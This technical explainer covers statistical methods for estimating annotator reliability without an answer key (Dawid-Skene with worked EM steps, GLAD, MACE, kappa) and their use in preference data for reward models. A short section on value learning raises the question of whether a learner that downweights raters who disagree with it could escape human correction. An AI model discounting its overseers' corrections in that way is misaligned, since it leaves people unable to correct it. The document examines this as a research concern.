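# Estimating rater reliability from data, and what it means for value learning

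## Why raters disagree and what can be used to judge them

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments, such as whether a message is abusive or which of two chatbot answers is better. A rater is a person who makes these judgments, or a model that makes them in a person's place. Raters differ in reliability, which is the probability that a rater's label matches the correct answer. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate reliability without an answer key, and many later methods build on theirs. Developers now apply such methods to preferences about language model output, where it is much less clear that every question has a correct answer.

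*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two preference data sets. One of them, MultiPref, includes a pair of responses to the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One response says physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other starts listing ways to do it. Three hypothetical raters disagree about this pair. Ana prefers the refusal because she thinks hitting animals is wrong and an assistant should say so. Ben prefers the list because he takes "physically" to include a tug on the leash and wants the question answered. Carl has forty pairs left before his shift ends and picks the list because it is on the right. The vote is two to one for the list. Whose vote should the learner (the model trained on these labels) use?

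### How comparisons become a reward model

Training can often do without raters when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming. But no program can check whether a story is engaging, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), so developers still pay people to compare responses for such tasks. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. They then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

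Raters need not supply any scores. Training can infer them from the choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

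If the developer trains on all three labels for the pet question, the best-fitting probability for the list is two thirds, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 2, or 0.69. Many developers instead take a majority vote, which keeps the label that most raters gave and discards the count. The only remaining label favors the list, so the fit keeps improving as the gap between the scores grows. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that existing methods treat a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote.

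To see the effect in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. The model trained on majority labels assigned an average probability of 0.79 to the response it ranked higher on pairs where the raters agreed, and 0.66 on pairs that most raters called a tie. Training on every label separately lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58. Even so, the predicted preference was about as strong on pairs that split the raters as on pairs where they agreed.

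The formula has no term for which rater answered. A 0.73 probability of choosing A is equally consistent with 73% of raters preferring A and no one making mistakes, or with every rater preferring A but choosing B by mistake 27% of the time. The comparisons cannot distinguish these cases unless the same raters see the same pair again.

### Four causes of disagreement

Carelessness, lack of knowledge, an ambiguous question and different values can all produce the same split vote. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on rater disagreement, cites research on offensive language that grouped the causes very similarly and found that subjectivity was the main one.

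Carl is careless, and his click carries no information about the pair. Xu and Jurgens also cite a finding that raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Not all of that inconsistency is inattention. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some people have no settled preference but answer anyway.

A rater can also try hard and still not know the right answer. The rater guidelines for the data set in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) include an example that asks for the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm. Raters are supposed to reject both, because the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. A rater who doesn't look it up may well pick one, and raters who make the same arithmetic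 mistake will pick the same one.

Other disagreements arise because the item is ambiguous. Given the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described in the first person how robust and scalable it was, while another printed a database prompt and waited for input. Both responses fit the prompt. Instructions to raters can be just as ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always uses one of these meanings will look consistent.

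Ana and Ben would disagree less if the prompt made clear whether it meant hitting. They would still disagree about what an assistant should do with such a request, and more facts about dogs would not settle that. Milder differences of this kind are common in preference data. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, notes that people may want a cautious answer in safety-critical work but dislike one in casual conversation. It lists this under preference ambiguity, separately from label noise.

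Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, their other data set. They judged that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of these disagreements. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. This is strong evidence against treating every dissenter as a bad rater. The percentages are uncertain, though, because the researchers assigned causes by hand and agreed with one another only moderately. The analysis also probably understates carelessness, because a misclick can't be detected from the text of two responses, and someone who looks for a sensible reason to prefer either one will usually find it.

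The right remedy depends on why the raters disagree. Giving Carl less weight loses nothing useful. Giving less weight to a rater who lacks knowledge helps on the items they don't understand, but the same person may be the best judge of other items. Reweighting raters cannot fix an ambiguous prompt, so someone has to rewrite it or record both readings. If the developer gives Ana less weight, the reward model's scores become more decisive because they leave out what she values.

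### Three kinds of evidence about a rater

Judging a rater unreliable requires comparing their labels with something else, which can be the known answers to gold questions, other raters' labels, or the learner's own predictions.

A gold question is an item with a known, trusted answer. The developer mixes gold questions in with the ordinary items, and the share a rater gets right estimates their accuracy, meaning their reliability where the true answers are known. The estimate is direct but rough. A rater who gets 40 out of 50 right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

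This evidence depends on an accurate answer key. It also assumes that raters cannot spot the gold questions and that they perform similarly on the rest. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that raters may work together to identify gold questions and take more care over those alone. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much disguise matters in an experiment with 90 raters. They compared planted instructions, such as "Please select the first option", with gold questions that looked like ordinary preference pairs. In both conditions, they measured accuracy on the remaining pairs for raters who passed every check and for raters who failed at least one. The accuracy gap between the two groups was larger with the ordinary-looking questions, so those questions identified good raters better.

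Liu and colleagues also require that the answer to a gold question be certain, because when thoughtful people disagree about a pair, a rater's choice doesn't show whether the rater was careless. As a result, gold questions test raters on the easy part of the job. To use the pet prompt as a gold question, someone would first have to decide whether Ana or Ben is right.

Raters can be judged by their agreement with one another, without an answer key. The statistical model makes the single-truth assumption: each item has one correct answer for all raters. This latent answer is unobserved, so the model uses the whole pattern of labels to estimate how often each rater matches it. The standard version also assumes that raters err independently of one another once the latent answer is fixed, and in practice it needs most of them to do better than chance. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to preference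 data by assuming a latent true preference for every comparison. They add that they mean a statistical summary of conflicting labels and do not intend to force a single objectively correct answer. A rater who keeps departing from the summary still gets a low reliability score, whatever the reason.

Agreement with the learner's own predictions can be used to judge raters even when each item has only one label. In the training method from *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the learner's current prediction and the rater's estimated reliability together determine the probability that a label is correct. That probability sets the label's weight in training, and its average over all of a rater's labels becomes the rater's new estimated reliability. The method assumes that the learner is already right, or right often enough. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reliabilities if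 the learner's probabilities exactly match the real distribution of preferences, but such a learner would have nothing left to learn from the raters.

Developers often mix these kinds of evidence, and the mixture is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues choose as gold questions the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, and suggest that human experts then filter them. Without that filtering, the gold questions test whether a rater agrees with the model. CROWDLAB, which Xu and Jurgens describe, adds a classifier's predictions to the raters' labels and treats the classifier as one more rater. Anyone auditing such a system should therefore check where each "correct" answer came from.

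Whether Ana is judged reliable depends on the evidence used. Judged by agreement with other raters, she looks unreliable, because Carl's rating puts her in the minority. If the learner already refuses requests like this one, judging raters by agreement with its predictions makes Ana look more reliable and Ben less.

### Why majority vote and agreement rates do not measure accuracy

Majority vote often supplies the training label, but scoring raters by how often they agree with it can hide large differences in their reliability. Majority vote implicitly treats raters as equally reliable and independent, as Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024). Suppose that three raters answer yes-or-no questions independently, and that one of them is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%. Their majority is right about 82% of the time, less often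 than the best rater alone. When the other two outvote her, she is right in about nine cases out of ten. She agrees with the majority 83% of the time and each of the others does so 76% of the time, so a 35-point gap in accuracy becomes a 7-point gap in agreement.

The raw agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, has a further problem with chance. Two raters who each call 90% of messages harmless at random, without reading them, will agree on 82% of messages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

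κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement observed and p_e the agreement to expect if the two raters labelled independently. For the pair who never read the messages, κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.8 as strong agreement.

A high kappa still does not show that raters are accurate, because raters who share a misconception can agree perfectly. Majority labels can also be accurate when agreement is low. If 25 independent raters are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, any two of them agree on only 52% of items, but the majority is right on about 85%. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, call standard agreement measures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a high-quality set of labels.

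Developers can also raise agreement by choosing which labels to keep. The raw preferences that Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer2-Preference had a kappa of 0.489, using a version that penalizes large disagreements more. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. Kappa rose to 0.843. Because the filter selects for agreement, kappa was almost certain to rise, and it would have risen just as much if the outliers had been the experts. The filter may well have removed a good deal of careless work too.

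### Value learning and oversight

A mistake about who is reliable matters more when the labels express people's values. In value learning, an AI system tries to infer what people want or care about from their behaviour, including their comparisons and corrections, instead of having its goals written by hand. Training a reward model on human preferences is one form of value learning. Any such inference needs an assumption about how behaviour relates to values, including how often people choose something other than what they want.

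Oversight is the ability of people to check, correct or stop an AI system. Labeling is one way to exercise it. A rater who marks a response as harmful is correcting the learner, but the correction works only if it changes what the learner does. It may not if the training method attributes the label to the rater's unreliability.

If a learner gives less weight to raters it estimates to be unreliable, does it end up following its own judgment because it discounts labels for disagreeing with it? And when does a system's inference that people are unreliable weaken their ability to correct it?

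## Estimating accuracy and answers together with the Dawid-Skene model

A procedure that discounts unreliable raters must first estimate their reliability. Without an answer key, it must also estimate the answers, and each estimate depends on the other. The usual solution is the model that Dawid and Skene (1979) devised for errors in patient records, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*.

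Their example data came from five anaesthetists, who read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before an operation on a four-point scale. The first anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, for a total of 315 ratings across all five, according to R Documentation's *anesthesia*. In the transcription of the data hosted by G-Node, the first anaesthetist's three ratings differed on 13 of the 45 forms.

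Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to these ratings without using a known correct category for any patient. They estimated that about 38% of the patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. They also estimated that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate, with errors that were mostly one category off. For example, when a patient belonged in category 1, the first anaesthetist had an estimated 86% chance of choosing category 1 and a 10% chance of choosing category 2. The fit left almost no doubt about the category for 40 of the 45 patients.

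### The model

Suppose that there are K possible labels. The model assumes that each item i has one latent answer, and it has two sets of unknown numbers:

- π_k is the share of items whose latent answer is k.
- θ_j(k, l) is the probability that rater j gives the label l when the latent answer is k. For each rater these numbers form a confusion matrix, with one row for each latent answer. The diagonal holds the chances of a correct label.

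If y_ij is the label that rater j gave to item i, the probability of all the labels together is

P(labels) = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

The product over j, which covers the raters who labeled item i, is the probability of their labels if the latent answer is k. Since the latent answer is unknown, the formula weights this probability by π_k and sums over all possible k. It then multiplies the sums for all the items to get the probability of all the labels. As a function of π and θ, this probability is the likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the values of π and θ that maximize it.

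Multiplying across raters assumes that they err independently. The model also assumes that a rater's error rates are the same for every item with a given latent answer, so it can't account for some items being unusually hard. Even with these simplifications, it has many parameters to estimate. With four categories, each confusion matrix has 12 free entries, so the model has to estimate 63 parameters from the anaesthetists' 315 ratings.

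### Turning reliability into a weight

In a simpler version, the one-coin model, each rater has a single reliability p_j, whatever the latent answer. Take three raters who answer yes-or-no questions: A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 70%. If A says yes, that is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely when the answer is yes as when it is no. Bayes' rule multiplies such ratios across the raters, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

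ln(odds of yes) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + Σ over raters who said yes of ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)) − Σ over raters who said no of ln(p_j/(1 − p_j))

Here π is the share of questions whose answer is yes. So the best combination is a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is ln(p/(1 − p)). *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (Li, Yu and Zhou, 2013) also derives this rule. The weights are ln 9 = 2.20 for A, ln 4 = 1.39 for B and ln(7/3) = 0.85 for C. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) cites Nitzan and Paroush's 1982 work for the rule and describes Dawid-Skene as an approximation to it that needs no answer key.

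Suppose A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and yes and no are equally common. If A says yes while B and C say no, the labels have probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the answer is yes and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is no. The probability of yes is 0.054/0.110, or 49%, and the probability of no is 51%. No is slightly more likely because the log-odds weights of B and C add up to 2.23, while A's is 2.20. If A were right 91% of the time, yes would be more likely.

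With these three reliabilities, the weighted vote always agrees with the majority and is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than A alone. The weights also give the chance that each answer is right, which is 99% when all three raters agree and 51% when B and C outvote A.

The other terms can matter as much as the weights. If the answer is yes for only 20% of the questions, the first term subtracts 1.39 and the probability of yes in the disputed case falls to 19%. A rater who is right 50% of the time has a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20 and is as informative as A, once the procedure reverses their answers.

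A full confusion matrix lets a rater's weight depend on the label they give. For example, a rater might catch 95% of abusive messages but also flag half of the harmless ones. Their "abusive" label has a weight of only ln(0.95/0.5) = 0.64. Their "harmless" label has a weight of ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30, which is more than A's, because they rarely let an abusive message through. If the two kinds of message are equally common, this rater is right 72.5% of the time, and a single weight based on that figure would be too high for "abusive" and too low for "harmless".

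Passonneau and Carpenter give an example where such adjustments reverse the majority vote. Two raters choose category 1, and a third, more accurate rater chooses category 2, which covers 80% of items. The probability of category 1 is then 11%. They also show that a rater whose labels don't depend on the latent answer has no effect. If Carl always picks the response on the right, his matrix has two identical rows, so his label cancels out.

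*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) measured how much the extra detail improves accuracy. When some raters were adversarial, Dawid-Skene labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote, and 3.9 to 7.0 points more accurate than a vote with one reliability weight per rater. The lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when raters missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Without the adversarial raters, the lead over majority vote was only 3.0 to 3.5 points.

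### The EM steps, with an example by hand

When the raters' reliabilities are unknown, expectation-maximization starts from a rough guess at the answers and alternates between two steps.

The E-step takes the current π and θ as correct and computes q_ik, the probability that item i has the latent answer k:

q_ik = π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij)

The numerator is the term for answer k in the likelihood. The denominator adds up the same term for every possible answer m, so that the probabilities for each item sum to 1.

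The M-step takes these probabilities as correct and re-estimates the rest by counting:

π_k = (1/I) Σ_i q_ik

θ_j(k, l) = (Σ of q_ik over the items that j labeled l) / (Σ of q_ik over all the items that j labeled)

Here I is the number of items. With an answer key, every q_ik would be 0 or 1, and the second formula would give the share of class k items that rater j labeled l. Without one, an item that is 70% likely to belong to class k counts as 0.7 of an item.

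Suppose A, B and C all answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. They agree on four questions, A is the lone dissenter on one, B on two and C on three. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the one-coin model and fixes π at one half. If the majority is always right, A has 9 right answers out of 10, B has 8 and C has 7, so the starting reliabilities are the ones used above. The table shows the estimated probability that the majority is right.

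| Labels | Questions | Starting guess | First E-step | Second E-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A dissents | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| B dissents | 2 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| C dissents | 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The M-step between the two E-steps updates each rater's reliability. A's expected number of right answers is 4 × 0.988 + 0.491 + 2 × 0.840 + 3 × 0.939 = 8.94 out of 10, so A's reliability becomes 0.894. B's falls from 0.80 to 0.760 and C's from 0.70 to 0.632. In the second E-step, the labels on the question where A disagrees with B and C have probability 0.894 × 0.240 × 0.368 = 0.079 if A is right and 0.106 × 0.760 × 0.632 = 0.051 if B and C are. The probability that A is right rises from 49% to 61%, so the model now favors A's answer over the majority's.

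Both rounds use the same labels. A's estimated reliability rose because A agrees with B on seven questions and with C on six, while B and C agree with each other on only five. As B and C lose weight, A's answers have more influence on the estimated latent answers, which the model then uses to score A. Further rounds slowly move A's reliability toward 1.00, B's toward 0.70 and C's toward 0.60. The last two figures are the rates at which B and C agree with A, because the model ends up treating A's answers as correct on the evidence of ten questions.

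### Starting values, smoothing and stopping

The procedure can't revise a reliability estimate of exactly 0 or 1. If it starts on the same ten questions with B's reliability at 1.00, it treats B's answers as certain to be right, so the next M-step gives B 1.00 again. It stays at this solution even though the data are about 18% less probable under it than under the solution that favors A. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, avoid this problem by keeping every estimate a small distance from 0 and 1.

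The anaesthetists' data contain a real case, patient 2, who received five 3s and two 4s. According to the transcription at G-Node, the 1979 solution put this patient in category 4, but the refit by Pullin and colleagues gives category 3 a probability of 98%. The second anaesthetist's ratings account for much of the difference. In the 1979 solution, this rater gave a 4 to all three patients in category 4 and a 3 to all five in category 3, so the rater's estimated chance of giving a 4 to a category 3 patient is zero. Because this rater gave patient 2 a 4, the product for category 3 includes that zero, which rules the category out however many colleagues chose it. The two fits disagree on four of the 45 patients, all among the five whose categories were least certain in the refit.

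The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a few imaginary labels to each rater's record before the M-step counts the real ones. By default, Pullin and colleagues add the equivalent of eight labels for each possible true answer, 60% of them correct. If a rater has labeled five items of one class, apparently all correctly, the unsmoothed estimate of their accuracy on that class is 100%. With two classes, smoothing lowers it to (5 + 4.8)/(5 + 8), or about 75%. After 500 labels, the imaginary eight hardly affect the estimate. Pullin and colleagues also prefer to average over many plausible parameter values, because using only the best-fitting ones tends to understate uncertainty.

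Smoothing can also be used to declare someone reliable. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, gave its in-house experts 50 imaginary correct labels because they had no record with the crowd. If such an expert got five of their first ten real labels on one class wrong, their estimated accuracy would still be 55/60, or 92%. That may be reasonable for vetted experts, but anyone auditing a procedure should look for these numbers, since they can determine who counts as reliable before anyone has labeled an item.

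Majority vote is the common starting point, but gold questions can provide a better one. *VGGSounder* fixed the answers to its gold items and used each rater's errors on those items to set their initial confusion matrix. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as raters and set the starting values from 400 human-labeled items. With only two raters, it needed those human labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) requires at least three informative raters before it relies on the raters' labels alone.

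The GitHub study stopped fitting the model when the log-likelihood changed by less than one millionth, or after 100 rounds. A loose threshold can end a run too early, because the estimates can change slowly long before they settle. In the ten-question example, A's estimated reliability soon moves by only half a percentage point per round while it is still ten points from its final value.

EM never lowers the likelihood, but the likelihood can have several peaks. Different starting values can therefore lead to different solutions, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. A sensible precaution is to run the procedure from several starts, keep the solution with the highest likelihood and check which answers changed between runs. This cannot resolve the sign ambiguity, because reversing every answer and every reliability leaves the likelihood unchanged.

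Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead compute a better starting point for EM. They divide the raters into three groups and estimate rough confusion matrices from how the groups' labels vary together. A single round of EM then brings error rates close to the theoretical optimum, provided that in each group the average rater is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues report that this method had lower error rates than majority vote on three standard data sets, with 29.6% against 34.9% on judgments of search results, 12.0% against 21.3% on bird images, and 7.1% against 10.3% on whether one sentence follows from another.

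### What convergence theory guarantees

For decades the method had a good practical record and little theory behind it. Gao and Zhou supplied some for the one-coin model. With their own starting values and estimates kept away from 0 and 1, they prove that the average error in the estimated answers is at most

exp(−½ · n · max(ν, D))

where n is the number of raters. The quantity ν is the average of (2p_j − 1)², to which a perfect rater contributes 1 and a coin-flipper 0, so it roughly measures the share of experts. D depends on the average reliability. If every rater has the same reliability p, above one half, D is (2p − 1) · ln(p/(1 − p)). For raters who are all right 80% of the time, ν is 0.36 and D is 0.83, so each additional rater lowers the bound by about a third. The bound holds from the first round onward, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of items grows. Gao and Zhou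 also show that no other method can improve on this exponent by more than a constant factor.

They prove a similar result for the reliabilities. With 10,000 items, every estimate should be within about six percentage points of the truth. The average squared error is close to what one would get by marking the raters against a real answer key.

These guarantees are strong, but they hold only under demanding conditions. Every rater must label every item, and the number of items must exceed the square of the number of raters multiplied by the logarithm of the number of items. With 20 raters, each must label more than 3,200 items. Yes and no must not be equally common, because the starting values depend on the imbalance. The average rater must also do better than chance, or the procedure may reverse all the answers. A preference data set in which three to five people from a pool of hundreds see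 each pair is far from this setting. The theorem is good evidence that the approach is sound, but we can infer little from it about any particular run on such data.

Gao and Zhou also compare the method with majority vote in two invented crowds. In the first, a few raters are experts who are always right, and the rest guess. With 10 experts and 90 guessers, majority vote gets about 15% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Given enough items, EM can identify the experts because they always agree with one another, and the error rate falls almost to zero.

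In the second crowd, half the raters know one kind of item and half know another. Each rater is right 80% of the time on the familiar kind and 50% on the other. Almost all items are of the first kind. The method gives more weight to the raters who know this common kind, and it gives them the same extra weight on the rare kind, where they are guessing. Gao and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 0.3, the total error is at least an eighth of the number of rare items. This holds for any number of raters, as long as the number of items grows fast enough. Majority vote weights all raters equally, so its errors disappear quickly as the number of raters grows. In data about people's values, the rare items might be the ones that only a minority of raters understand.

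### Word senses: what the model adds to agreement statistics

Passonneau and Carpenter used the model on deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, a task with notoriously low agreement. Trained college students had labeled about 1,000 sentences for each of 116 words, usually with one student per sentence. On the small shared sample, their agreement ranged from very high to no better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter picked 45 of the words at random and paid 228 untrained online raters to label them again, with 20 to 25 labels for most sentences. They then fitted the model.

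Agreement among the students was a poor guide to how many sentences the crowd could settle. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.20 for the verb "ask" and 0.26 for "help". Yet the model gave one sense a probability of at least 0.99 in 83% of sentences with "ask" and 81% with "help". For 42 of the 45 words the share was 80%. The model separates the sentences that are nearly settled from those that need another look, whereas an agreement statistic gives only one number for a whole word.

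The confusion matrices also showed what kinds of errors raters made. Many raters overused sense 1 of "help". When one of them chose it, the right answer was often sense 6, so even a wrong label was evidence about the right answer. For "add", the raters' average accuracy was 90% on the most common sense and 19% on one of the rare ones, a difference that a single reliability score per rater would have hidden.

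Each final label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for each of the students' labels. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude that a label inferred from many untrained raters is preferable to one from a single trained rater. That is plausible, but much of the benefit may come from having 20 labels instead of one. They also had no independent answer key, so they could not check which set was more accurate.

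The probabilities of 0.99 may also be too high. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared such probabilities with known answers in 39 data sets labeled by people. Dawid-Skene was generally overconfident, while majority vote, with the share of votes as its confidence, was underconfident. One of the data sets was the sentence-inference task mentioned above, on which Dawid-Skene gets 93% of the answers right, according to a tutorial from EACL (2021). On that task, Singer and colleagues found an average gap of 6.8 percentage points between Dawid-Skene's confidence and its accuracy. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been close to 100%.

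When Singer and colleagues had language models label the same sentences, the gap was 8.9 points for Dawid-Skene and 1.5 for plain vote shares. They prove that Dawid-Skene's probabilities would be accurate if its model and parameters were exactly right, so the overconfidence must come from errors in one or the other. A developer who plans to use the probabilities as training weights can check them against a few hundred gold questions and rescale them.

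High confidence in an answer also doesn't mean that the categories make sense. In 19% of the sentences with the verb "meet", the trained students chose "fill or meet a want or need" and the largest group of online raters chose "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary no longer listed the second of these senses.

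## Choosing a model that accounts for difficulty, bias and item content

The Dawid-Skene model uses one confusion matrix per rater for all items, easy or hard, and ignores their content. Later models fix these problems, usually by adding parameters. But all the parameters have to be estimated from the same labels, so a more realistic model can give worse answers.

### Item difficulty

Suppose that one rater happens to get mostly hard items. Dawid-Skene will underrate her, because it can explain her mistakes only by her own error rates. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model called GLAD, which gives each item a difficulty as well. For yes-or-no questions, the probability that a label is correct is

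P(rater j is correct on item i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j b_i))

Here a_j is the rater's ability, and b_i is a positive number that is larger for easier items. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on an easy item with b = 2, but only 62% of the time on a hard item with b = 0.25. A rater with zero ability is guessing, and one with negative ability is usually wrong.

A label's weight was ln(p/(1 − p)) in the one-coin model. In GLAD it is a_j b_i, which is 4 for this rater on the easy item and 0.5 on the hard one. Since b_i multiplies every vote on an item equally, difficulty lowers the confidence in the winning answer but can't directly change which answer wins, at least when yes and no are equally common. It changes answers indirectly, through the ability estimates, because a mistake on an easy item lowers a rater's estimated ability much more than a mistake on an item that split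 the whole crowd.

Whitehill and colleagues tested this with 50 simulated raters who each labeled 1,000 images. Half of the images were so easy that every rater labeled them correctly. On the other half, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. GLAD mislabeled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. These error rates fit a crowd of about two good raters and 48 bad ones. The paper gives the ratio of good raters to bad as 25 to 1, but with that ratio majority vote would have made almost no mistakes.

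In that crowd, good raters are right on 97.5% of all images and bad raters on 77%, so a model that ignores difficulty and assigns each rater a single reliability gives a good rater about three times the weight of a bad one. Only the hard images are in doubt, and on those the ratio should be about 18 to 1.

Whitehill and colleagues also asked 20 online raters to judge whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment or were merely social. GLAD's answers matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority vote, a difference of ten photographs. Calling every smile social would have matched the experts on 64%.

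GLAD can't represent trick questions, because it gives any rater with positive ability at least a 50% chance of answering correctly. Item response theory, the statistical study of tests, has models that can. The simplest replaces the product a_j b_i with the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty, so a hard enough item pushes the chance of a correct answer toward zero. Without an answer key, though, the main sign of a trick question is that the better raters disagree with the majority.

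These models also treat ambiguous items as hard. GLAD would attribute part of the disagreement about the pet question to difficulty, so it would penalize Ana less than Dawid-Skene would. That is an improvement, but GLAD still assumes that the question has one correct answer, which a sufficiently able rater would find.

Difficulty is worth modeling when each item has several labels and items differ widely in difficulty. With three labels per yes-or-no item, the vote is either unanimous or two to one, which gives very little information about how hard the item is. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to six data sets, once with the true answers and once without. The ability estimates from the two fits agreed closely on all but one data set. The difficulty estimates agreed less well, and the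 additional item parameters in the more complex models were even harder to recover.

### Guessing and consistent bias

With ten possible labels, a confusion matrix has 90 free entries, which is hopeless for a rater who has labeled sixty items. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, describe each rater with only ten numbers. Their model assumes that rater j gives the correct answer with probability t_j and otherwise picks a label out of habit, without regard to the item:

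P(label l when the latent answer is k) = t_j + (1 − t_j) h_j(l) if l = k, and (1 − t_j) h_j(l) if not

The numbers h_j(l) describe the habit. Carl, who always picks the response on the right, has t = 0 and h = 1 for that response. A rater who knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin has t = 0.6 but is correct 80% of the time, so t is not the rater's accuracy.

Hovy and colleagues checked whether t identifies good raters. On a task where 164 raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, t had a correlation of 0.87 with the raters' true accuracy, compared with 0.78 for a rater's average agreement with the others and 0.70 for average kappa. On a word-sense task where almost everyone was right, the correlation for t was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.90 after they added a prior under which most raters either try hard or don't try at all.

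The gains in answer accuracy were smaller. MACE got 93% of answers right on the sentence task, compared with 90% for majority vote. On a task about the order of events, MACE got 94% and majority vote got 93%. Leaving out the 10% of items with the least certain answers raised MACE's accuracy to 95% and 97% on the two tasks. A developer can send such items to more raters instead of discarding them.

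MACE uses fewer parameters by assuming that a rater who tries is always right, which Hovy and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. As a result, it counts both honest mistakes and sincere disagreement as guessing. If Ana is often in the minority, her t will fall toward Carl's.

MACE also can't represent a rater who regularly mistakes one particular label for another, because its guesses don't depend on the latent answer. This is a real loss, since a consistent bias leaves information in the labels that a full confusion matrix can recover. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, measure that information with a score. For yes-or-no questions, it uses the rater's sensitivity, the share of true yes items they label yes, and their specificity, the share of true no items they label no:

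spammer score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Despite its name, the score is 0 for a pure spammer and 1 for a perfect rater. Suppose that 10% of messages are abusive. A rater who calls every message harmless is right 90% of the time but scores 0, and their label leaves the chance that a message is abusive at 10%. The overcautious rater from the earlier example, who catches 95% of the abusive messages but flags half of the harmless ones, is right only 54.5% of the time but scores 0.20. This rater is far more useful, because the chance that a message is abusive falls to 1.1% when they call it harmless and rises to 17% when they flag it.

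With more than two labels, the score is the sum of the squared differences between every pair of rows in the confusion matrix, divided by K(K − 1), where K is the number of labels. Identical rows again give 0, and a perfect matrix gives 1.

Because of the square, a rater who is right 10% of the time scores 0.64, the same as one who is right 90% of the time. This makes sense if the first rater has confused the yes and no buttons. It is more troubling with preferences, because a method that reverses a persistent dissenter's labels counts her votes as support for the responses she rejected.

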